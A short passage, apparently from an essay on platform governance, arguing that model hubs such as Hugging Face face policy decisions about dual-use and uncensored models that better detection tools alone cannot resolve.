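The hub also can't decide what to do from a test result alone. A model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful to the people who repair them, and Gorwa and Veale count such open-ended tools among the trickiest problems in platform governance. Hubs also don't always act on what they already know. Stokel-Walker questions how Hugging Face is following its own content policy on uncensored models. A hub that leaves those models up needs to decide what to do with the models it finds more than it needs a better detector.
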